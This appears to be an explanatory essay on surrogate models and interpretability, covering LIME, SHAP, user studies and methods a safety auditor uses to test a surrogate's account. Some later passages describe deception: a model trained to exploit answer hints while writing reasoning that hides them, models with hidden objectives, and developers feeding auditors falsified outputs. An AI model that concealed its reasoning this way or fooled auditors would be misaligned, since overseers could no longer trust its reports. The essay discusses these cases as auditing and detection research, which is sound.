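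Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start. When the data are tables of meaningful features, Rudin reports, simple models are often about as accurate as neural networks. For instance, three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped the team correct the data. Where a readable model is about as accurate, there is little reason to settle for an inexact surrogate.

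### Surrogates as idealised models

Many developers find neural networks clearly more accurate than readable models at tasks such as translation and image recognition. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends the use of surrogates in such cases. Fleisher grants that surrogates compute a different function from the original network and that their outputs don't match it perfectly. But successful scientific models have the same two defects, so Fleisher argues that these defects don't make a surrogate unlikely to provide significant understanding.

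The main example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the simple law gives a pressure 0.4% higher than the corrected equation does. In a quarter-litre container, the difference is about 60%. The law is false in both cases, but someone who learns it at school still comes to understand something about gases.

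Fleisher counts a person as understanding an event if they accept an explanation containing information about its causes and are able to use that information. Deliberate falsehoods can help with this in several ways, and Fleisher finds all of them in LIME:

- **Simplification.** A person could work out LIME's weighted sum with pen and paper.
- **Flagging.** Setting something to zero signals that it makes no important difference. The gas law does this with the forces between molecules, and LIME does it by greying out parts of an image.
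- **Focus.** A model can leave out real causes to bring out one pattern. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with others that have not. Biologists explain this as a repeated game between two bats, in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are absurd, but they isolate the long-run benefit of returning favours. LIME similarly ignores large changes to the input, since a loan applicant is more likely to manage a small rise in income than a transformation of their finances.

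The comparison between LIME and the ideal gas law is weakest on flagging which factors can be ignored. Physicists can leave out the forces between molecules because they can show that these hardly matter at low pressure. LIME sometimes gives zero weight to an input that matters a great deal, as it did with "bad" in the review "not bad". A chemist also knows roughly when the gas law will fail. LIME's users have no theory of the network from which to predict when its formula will fail, only a score for how well the formula fits near the input being explained.

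This does not refute Fleisher's modest conclusion that no objection in principle rules out gaining understanding from surrogates. Fleisher accepts that LIME and SHAP often disagree and that successful uses may be rare at present. Fleisher also holds that when a bank owes an applicant the reason for a refusal, the reason it gives must be true.

### Which distortions a purpose allows

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that a false model can be a good one and asks how to tell when it is. In 2021, a Dutch health institute modelled nitrogen pollution as if deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while letting deposits from farms travel much further. The 5-kilometre limit made the calculation easier but shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the modellers later dropped it. The gas law contains falsehoods too, so falsehood alone can't explain what was wrong with the Dutch model.

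Sullivan's answer is that a distortion has to suit the purpose of the model. Researchers should ask what an explanation is for, what kind of simplification they are using and why it is justified, how they could test whether it succeeds, and whether users will understand its limits. If LIME is supposed to work like the gas law, it may distort only things that make no difference to the result. Sullivan suggests possible tests of this. With h for the target model and g for the surrogate, two of them are:

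map: g(x) = h(x) for every input x

elimination: h(x without Y) = h(x) for every set Y of features that g treats as irrelevant

Researchers could also require either condition to hold only with some minimum probability. In the hospital example, the surrogate that reads the wrong entry passes a loose version of the map condition, because it agrees with the network on 95% of ordinary forms. It fails the elimination condition because it treats the chest-drain entry as irrelevant, although deleting a "yes" there removes the network's flag.

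Elimination is the better check on which inputs matter, though a surrogate can pass it trivially by treating every input as relevant. It also has to be repeated for each case, and it doesn't test the steps between input and output. Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP are at risk of failing as idealisations. In an earlier comparison, the most faithful method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied elimination. The usual deletion tests remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check that the output changes, which is nearly the opposite of elimination.

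Different purposes can also call for different distortions. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's gender. Advice on getting a loan next time might leave gender out and suggest paying off some debt, since the applicant can act on that. Sullivan accepts this omission if the bank makes clear that it is giving advice. If the bank presented the same text as the reason for the refusal, it would be concealing discrimination. Such omissions can mislead people. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that experts trusted a classifier far more when a high-fidelity explanation omitted features they would have objected to.

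Sullivan also suggests using several surrogates together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. But there is no agreed rule for combining conflicting explanations, and seeing several at once can confuse people. Sullivan thinks this approach may be useful only to engineers auditing a model.

### Judging explanations by their results

If an explanation's purpose decides which distortions are acceptable, perhaps the explanation only needs to be useful. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) argues for such a pragmatic view, on which a good explanation is one that its audience can grasp. For example, a slightly inaccurate account of evolution may help a small child more than a correct one. The paper also raises the worry that if the aim is only to make oncologists trust a diagnosis, hypnotising them could serve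 just as well.

A stricter version of the view avoids this problem. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), an explanation is good to the extent that it helps listeners achieve their own goals. In outline:

value of an explanation = expected benefit of acting with it − expected benefit of acting without it

An oncologist who is hypnotised into trusting a wrong diagnosis and follows it fails to cure the patient, so the hypnosis has negative value however much trust it produces. By the same standard, an explanation can help one person and harm another. The surrogate that uses the collapsed-lung entry helps a nurse predict today's flags, but it harms a manager who relies on it when moving the form to the front desk.

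Some interpretability researchers have moved in this direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer networks. The team now picks problems that bear directly on safety and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the final goal. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested, in which adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activations worked better than more complex methods.

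*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that success on a proxy task supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed at the proxy task but fail at the real goal. Predicting flags on ordinary hospital forms is a poor proxy task because both the right explanation and the wrong one do well at it.

Pragmatists can accept this objection and choose proxy tasks on which the rival accounts make different predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want more from mechanistic interpretability, namely causal, mechanistic explanations that experiments could prove false. The disagreement may matter less in practice than in theory, because both sides have reason to run the same experiments. A wrong account of a network's causes is likely to mislead users who act on it in a new situation.

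### Choosing and repairing classifiers with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether LIME is useful to people. Two used the program that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism using words such as "Posting". The researchers trained a second version after removing many of the words that were unlikely to help with other texts, and tested both versions on web pages about the two subjects.

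| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by the usual test score would pick the worse classifier. The researchers recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw explanations of both classifiers for six documents, with at most six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. In each of four settings, most of the 100 participants chose correctly. They did best when LIME provided the explanations and a program selected documents that covered many influential words. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have chosen from the documents alone.

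In the next experiment, ten people each marked words that the original classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words, once for each person's list. Five new people then corrected each of the ten new versions, and five more corrected each version after that. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although each final classifier reflected only about 11 minutes of human work. This is good evidence that the explanations were useful, because a classifier's accuracy on new pages doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanations.

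For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photos were in snow and none of the huskies were, so it learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and the other for a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations.

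| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small. No comparison group looked at the photos again without explanations, and the two mistakes alone were a strong hint. Even so, a second look alone seems unlikely to have doubled the number of students who noticed the snow.

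In each of these experiments, users only had to spot an input that the classifier shouldn't rely on. They didn't need to know how the classifier processed it. Words from message headers and snow in the background looked wrong as soon as someone pointed them out. But checking explanations for anything odd would not reveal the hospital surrogate's error, because the entry it uses looks sensible.

### Cues that users do not suspect

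Users may also miss a bad cue if they have no reason to look for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only one of two groups that the classifier might rely on such cues.

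SmoothGrad highlights the pixels the output is most sensitive to, TCAV scores the importance of concepts a person defined in advance, and influence functions rank training images by how much they affected a prediction. None of these methods is a surrogate like LIME, but the results are still relevant to LIME because it also points to important inputs and leaves users to decide whether those inputs are reasonable. The table gives the median ratings.

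| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Bad classifier, no warning | Bad classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV's scores tended to reject the bad classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning. That is slightly harsh, since all three lowered the bad classifier's median rating from 4 to 3. But a rating of 3 would not keep a classifier out of use, and influence functions lowered the normal classifier's rating by just as much.

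The explanations were part of the problem. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely SmoothGrad's highlighting matched an ideal picture that marked only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. For dog photos with a tag, the score was 0.76 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.73 when it didn't, so the highlighting gave users little indication of whether the classifier relied on it. The highlighting methods also didn't reliably show when a classifier relied on a blurred background.

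The students in the husky experiment were in a better position because nearly half of them had thought of snow before they saw an explanation, and snow is easy to see. The two studies are therefore reasonably consistent: explanations can help people confirm visible cues they already suspect, but people shouldn't count on them to reveal ones they don't suspect.

### How correct an explanation has to be

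In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly varied how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Class A curves had an added peak and class B curves had an added valley, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap showed where to look but not which class the curve belonged to. For some groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that only part of it covered the added peak or valley. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

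| Share of heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions | People who named the right feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would score 50%, so a heatmap that was 70% correct was almost useless. It is unclear whether an 85% correct heatmap is worse than a perfect one, because the sample was too small to rule out either no difference or a gap of nearly 15 points. These percentages measure how well a highlighted region was placed, not fidelity, and the study used no real model or surrogate, so it doesn't show that a surrogate with 70% fidelity is useless.

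Many people predicted the AI's answers at close to chance even with perfect heatmaps. Of the 23 who predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly with a perfect heatmap, 12 named the right feature, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The nine may have resembled high-fidelity surrogates, giving the right answers with the wrong account of how the AI reached them. Baer and colleagues add that some may have learned the rule without being able to state it.

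People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the heatmaps were 70% correct, 40% still agreed, and when they were 55% correct, 37% did, though both groups predicted little better than chance. Users' own reports are therefore a bad measure of whether an explanation helped them.

Misplaced confidence can make users accept bad decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of more than 1,500 people, who were more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even wrong ones, when they saw explanations. Baer and colleagues describe another experiment in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds.

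*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, still recommends LIME for a quick explanation of one patient's prediction, but warns that LIME can mislead when its local surrogate misrepresents the model. A doctor can't detect this by reading the explanation, because a list of plausible symptoms looks the same whether or not the model used them.

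## How a safety auditor can test a surrogate's account

To find out whether a surrogate's account is right, an auditor has to turn it into predictions and check them against the target model. For example, if the account leaves out an input, changing only that input should never change the target's answer. If the account names a component inside the network, removing that component should change the target's behaviour. The predictions an auditor can check depend on what access the developer gives.

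| Access | Test | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Fidelity on rare, shifted or altered inputs | Failures hidden by a high average | Wrong reasons for right answers |
| Outputs | Changing one input at a time | Wrong claims about which inputs matter | Inputs that back each other up |
| Outputs | Comparing counterfactuals | Wrong thresholds | Wrong internal steps |
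| Outputs | Fitting several surrogates | Claims the data do not settle | Mistakes all the surrogates share |
| Output probabilities | Comparing attributions | Effects too small to change an answer | Wrong internal steps |
| Weights and internal values | Ablating components | Components wrongly named or left out | Components with backups |
| Weights and internal values | Comparing Jacobians | Skipped steps and memorised points | Effects of large changes |
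| Weights and internal values | Interchange interventions | Wrong intermediate values | Pathways created by the intervention |
| Weights and internal values | Compact proofs | Omissions that matter on any possible input | Which part of the account is at fault |

### An audit of a lending model

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans. The developer gives the auditor a surrogate with a single rule, which approves anyone with a credit score of at least 60. On 10,000 past applications, the rule matches the network 99% of the time. The application form records nationality but the rule doesn't use it, so the developer concludes that the network ignores nationality.

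In fact, the network requires a score of 70 from foreign applicants. Ten percent of applicants are foreign, and 10% of both foreign and domestic applicants score from 60 to 69.

| Applicants | Number | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens scoring 60–69 | 900 | approve | approve |
| Foreigners scoring 60–69 | 100 | refuse | approve |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | same as surrogate | same as network |

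The auditor submits each application twice, once as it is and once with the nationality switched. If the surrogate's account were right, no answer would change. But the network refuses the 900 citizens in the middle band and approves the 100 foreigners when their nationalities are switched, so 10% of its answers change. The surrogate disagrees with the network on only 1% of the real applications, but it is wrong about the effect of nationality on 10% of them.

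The test also needs only a small sample. With 30 randomly chosen applications, the chance that no answer changes is 0.9³⁰, or 4%. If the auditor only checked fidelity on those 30, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be 0.99³⁰, or 74%.

The auditor could also have detected a problem by scoring fidelity separately for each group, since it is 100% for citizens and 90% for foreigners, or by scoring it on the altered forms. After the switch, 9,000 applicants are foreign and 900 of them are in the middle band, so fidelity falls from 99% to 91%. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists this drop between original and altered inputs as a measure of a surrogate's robustness. A large drop suggests that the surrogate captures only superficial behaviour, while a small drop is reassuring only about the kinds of change the auditor tried.

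An auditor who changes one input at a time can miss inputs that the network uses. Suppose the form records nationality, passport and country of birth, and the network requires the higher score if at least two of them are foreign. If all three agree, switching any one entry changes nothing, so the auditor has to switch related entries together to find the effect. But some combinations never occur in real applications, and the network's outputs for them may not show how it treats real applicants.

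The network might also ignore all three entries and use something correlated with them, such as years at the current address. The surrogate would then be right about nationality, although foreign applicants might still do worse. The auditor has to compare the two groups' outcomes to find out whether they do.

### Counterfactuals and rival surrogates

A *counterfactual* is the smallest change to an input that would alter the answer. Comparing the surrogate's counterfactuals with the network's can expose an error in the surrogate's account even on inputs where their answers agree. For example, both refuse a foreign applicant with a score of 55, but the surrogate would accept the applicant with five more points, and the network only with 15 more.

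DFKI describes this comparison as one way to measure *internal fidelity*, the similarity between two models' reasons for their outputs. An auditor can also measure it by running an attribution method such as SHAP on both models and counting how many of the most important inputs they share. That score depends on the attribution method as well as the models, so the auditor should at least use the same method and settings on both. Changing inputs and observing the result is a more direct test.

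The auditor can also fit several surrogates of different kinds. In the lending example, a tree that tests both nationality and credit score would match the network on every application. The surrogate with 99% fidelity ignores nationality, so 99% fidelity is not enough to establish whether nationality matters. The auditor can next query the network on foreign applicants scoring 60–69, where the two surrogates differ.

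Agreement between surrogates is weaker evidence. If two inputs always vary together in the data, every surrogate may rely on the one the network doesn't use, perhaps because that input allows a slightly shorter rule.

### Whether the answers come from the model

All of these tests assume that the developer returns the model's real answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer who doesn't. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and replaced some of the classifiers' answers with the answer to a different input. They chose an input close to the original that produced the opposite answer with similar confidence. They then trained detectors to spot the replacements.

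The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing scores 0.5. Detectors given only yes/no answers scored about 0.5 however much data they had. Averaged over detectors of different sizes and amounts of data, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. With all three, the average was still only about 0.7, though it includes detectors with very little data. An auditor who gets only yes/no answers therefore has to trust the developer to return honest ones.

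If the developer is honest, an auditor can answer some questions from outputs alone. Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. With reasonably large detectors, more queries reduced the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10, and access to the classifier's internals by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap is a property of the outputs. Neither result depends on language models, and Goyal and colleagues used classifiers with only five inputs.

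### Comparing attributions with output probabilities

A yes/no answer doesn't show effects too small to change it. If the lending network also returns its probability of approval, an auditor who switches applicants' nationality might find a penalty at every score, even for applicants the bank would approve or refuse either way.

For a language model, the auditor can delete one sentence at a time and compare the changes in log-odds with the changes in the surrogate, as Chlenski and colleagues did. Two probabilities per query are enough. A language model computes a score for every possible token, and the logarithm of a token's probability is

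log P(token) = score(token) − C

where C depends on the scores of all the tokens together. When the auditor subtracts one log-probability from another, C cancels:

log P("true") − log P("false") = score("true") − score("false")

The result therefore measures the probability of one answer relative to the other. If the auditor measured only the probability of "true", a change could mean that a third word had become more likely.

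Chlenski and colleagues argue for a principle of "least privilege", meaning that a test should require no more access to the model than the claim being tested does. Output probabilities are enough to test a claim about which inputs the model relies on. If an interface returns only text but answers vary between runs, the auditor can estimate the probabilities by repeating the question. Small effects require many runs to detect. If a model answers "true" in 70 of 100 runs, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about 8,000 runs.

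Attributions have the same main weakness as single changes to a form, which is that they can miss information that appears more than once. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting only one may not change the output. Like the other tests on outputs, attributions also don't reveal whether the surrogate misdescribes the network's internal steps.

### Ablating what the account names and what it omits

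An auditor with access to the weights can test the account's claims about components. If the account is right, removing the components it names should stop the behaviour, and removing the components it omits should leave the behaviour intact. The tests catch different errors. An account that lists a single essential unit would pass the first test, and one that lists half the network would probably pass the second.

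*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) fits a sparse surrogate to the difference that fine-tuning made to a model's MLPs. Reasoning models often write words such as "wait" before reconsidering a step, and the study traced these words to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the surrogate's total. The features were necessary and sufficient for producing such words. Removing the features shortened responses, often without reducing accuracy.

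Removing a feature in a model that contains the surrogate shows what the surrogate depends on. To test the target model, an auditor also has to subtract the feature's contribution from the target's own internal values.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether their account of a model could leave out part of its mechanism. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers, and concluded that the order of the numbers hardly affects which ones the models attend to. When they set the order-dependent part of the attention step to zero, average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%, as their account predicted.

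Ablating one unit at a time can mislead an auditor when another unit takes over from the one removed. Suppose unit A is 1, unit B computes ReLU(1 − A), and the output is A + B. Normally B is 0 and the output is 1. If the auditor removes A, B becomes 1 and the output stays the same. Removing only B also leaves the output unchanged. These tests would suggest that neither unit matters, although removing both reduces the output to 0. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that large language models have such backups.

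An auditor can compare the surrogate's Jacobians with the network's, which tests small changes instead of removals. Olah proposed this remedy for transcoders that memorise data points. The auditor has to compare Jacobians between layers as well as from input to output, because two mechanisms that compute the same function have the same overall Jacobian. In the toy network for two XOR pairs, for instance, a small increase in the first-layer unit e raises the second-layer unit i by the same amount, but the corresponding effect in the cross-layer surrogate that skips a step is zero. An auditor should therefore check surrogates most carefully when their features reach across several layers.

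### Proofs that use the account

Ablation shows only what happens on the inputs the auditor tries. Gross and colleagues obtained a guarantee for all inputs by replacing the parts their account left out with the most harmful values those parts could take.

The models were trained to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, which allows 16.8 million inputs. The account says that a model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, then copies the one it attends to most. A proof based on this account divides the inputs into groups and checks the worst case in each. If the model still returns the largest number, every input in the group counts as correct. Otherwise they all count as errors. If the account is wrong, the proof may therefore guarantee a much lower accuracy than the model actually has, but the guarantee will still be true.

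| Proof strategy | Accuracy guaranteed | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check the model's main paths on simpler groups of inputs | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use the full account | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Use the full account with cruder estimates of the remaining error | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

Running the model on every input gives the best guarantee but requires no understanding of it, so a strong guarantee supports an account only if the proof is also short. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, guarantees were stronger for models whose attention step matched the account more closely. The relation was moderate, with an R² of 0.41 for the kind of proof that showed it most clearly.

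A weak guarantee is harder to interpret because the account may be wrong, or the proof may overestimate the effect of errors that mostly cancel in practice. If a network contains 100 unexplained errors of size 1 with random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors as a key obstacle. Their models had one layer and no MLP, and nobody can yet use the method to certify a large language model.

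### Interventions that create a pathway

Interchange interventions test an account's intermediate values by copying them from one run to another. The auditor has to restrict the alignment map, since a flexible enough map can make the test succeed for any algorithm that solves the task. A reasonable procedure is to allow only rotations at first, choose the layer and the pass mark in advance, and score the map on inputs not used to train it.

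Makelov and colleagues argue that even a map restricted to a single direction can mislead. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input x. It computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries x to the output. The value h₁ varies with the input but can't affect the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

To *patch* along a direction v of length 1, the analyst changes the base run's hidden values so that their component along v equals the source run's:

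patched = base + ( v·source − v·base ) v

The table shows what happens with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h₁ and h₂ equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch changes the output exactly as replacing x would, but leaves the value that carries x unchanged. The difference in h₁ between the two runs determines the size of the change, and half of that change goes into h₂, which then alters the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion* because the patch uses a pathway that is dormant during normal runs.

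This can also happen in real MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions can't affect the output, just like h₁.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands some milk to someone, and GPT-2 correctly names Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had found that the model uses the order of the two names and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov's team trained one direction inside this MLP, and another in the vector passed between layers, to control the model's use of name order. They then removed the part of each direction that can't affect later computation and patched along the rest. The middle column shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100%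 means that no preference remained on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction inside the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction between layers | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction inside the MLP had a much larger effect than replacing all of the MLP's values, and removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction between layers kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and that the direction between layers is faithful to how the model works.

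Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the method for training such directions, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the same check to h₃ in the toy network. The part of h₃'s direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the one direction that carries the signal.

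That calculation uses a vector shorter than 1. Scaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because in this network removing the disconnected part from either direction leaves the same vector. So Wu and colleagues' number is questionable, but they are right that the check doesn't reliably separate good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the coordinates swaps the directions' roles.

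The two groups also read the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues regard changing only 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything, and report figures of around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components may supply the same information, so a component that nearly halves the model's preference is important even if it rarely changes the prediction by itself. Wu and colleagues also see dormant pathways as real facts about a network's geometry, which interpretability methods ought to discover.

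A surrogate's account describes what the network does in normal use, so a patch that works by setting h₂ to 2 is poor evidence for it, whether or not "illusion" is the right word. Replacing a whole component is a useful second test because, as Geiger and colleagues explain, a standard interchange intervention uses only values that arise from actual inputs. If patching one direction has a large effect but replacing the whole component has almost none, the auditor should want further evidence before accepting an account that relies on that direction. The second test isn't decisive, because two real pathways inside the component could cancel each other out.

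Makelov and colleagues show that editing a fact in a model's weights can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model stored the fact in the weights that were edited.

### Trying the method on known cases

Before relying on one of these methods, an auditor can test it on a model with a planted mechanism. One person trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another builds a surrogate without being told what the behaviour is. If the surrogate's account leaves out the behaviour, the method probably isn't safe to rely on in the real audit. In one exercise that Goyal and colleagues describe, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

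Success on a planted behaviour is weaker evidence, because behaviours that emerge in ordinary training may be harder to find. The auditor also needs a control model that has no such behaviour.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that attributions, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software reported brain activity related to the emotions in the photographs because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

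An auditor should repeat the entire procedure, including the search for the best layer and map, on a network of the same design with random weights. If an account scores 90% on the trained model and 85% on the random one, most of its score is not evidence about what the model learned.

### Surrogate errors as a warning sign

A surrogate can also be useful when it fails. If a transcoder reconstructs a model's internal values well at first but badly after the model is trained further, the training has probably added a computation that the transcoder doesn't represent.

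In *Believe it or Not*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Singhal and Kumar trained a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to use hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hints. The trained model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. Singhal and Kumar then applied transcoders fitted to the original model, and the transcoders' errors pointed to new computation in layers 20–23. Two of the transcoders' features were active on every prompt tested in the trained model but never active in the original.

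The errors reflected both the use of hints and the format of the model's answers, which training had also changed. The part of the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change. A change in format would be the same for correct and incorrect hints, so it could explain much of the 0.971 correlation that Singhal and Kumar found between the errors in the two cases. They take this correlation as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content.

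High error is thus a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the cause. An unusual prompt can also cause high error, as with the garbled malware request that Anthropic's transcoders could not explain. Low error doesn't rule out a problem, because training might combine existing features in a harmful way without adding new ones. The method also can't find anything harmful already in the original model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that detectors of unusual internal values worked well on some tasks but not on all.

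### Reading the network's own neurons

Much of the difficulty comes from using a second model to describe the first. Researchers began fitting sparse surrogates because individual neurons seemed unreadable, and in late 2026 several groups argued that this was largely a mistake. In one essay, Cammarata proposes studying a network's neurons directly instead of training a second model. The essay's central estimate is that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative values are counted separately.

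*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and used the neurons to trace circuits. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a model needs at a time. The model it tested sends each token to a few groups of neurons. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in those groups, about 8%, raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by 2.9%.

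That result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold. An account of a large model's answer could therefore be very long, even if every neuron is readable.

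In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron look unrelated, and an automated description of them didn't mention "John".

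The "John" example shows that an auditor who works without a surrogate still needs tests, because someone has to describe each neuron and the description may be wrong. Keeping only the most active neurons is another fidelity test, and a small rise in average loss could hide the failure of a rare behaviour that depends on the discarded neurons. But an auditor who ablates a neuron at least knows that it is part of the network, unlike a transcoder's feature.

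Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The models they studied were open. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a comment on the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques apply to models with unpublished designs.

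### Access in 2026

Outside evaluators rarely get the access that most of these tests need. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that they receive inconsistent access to models, limited information that they often can't verify, and days instead of weeks to work. It proposes three levels of access, from queries with minimal information to full access to a model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that third parties verify developers' safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information".

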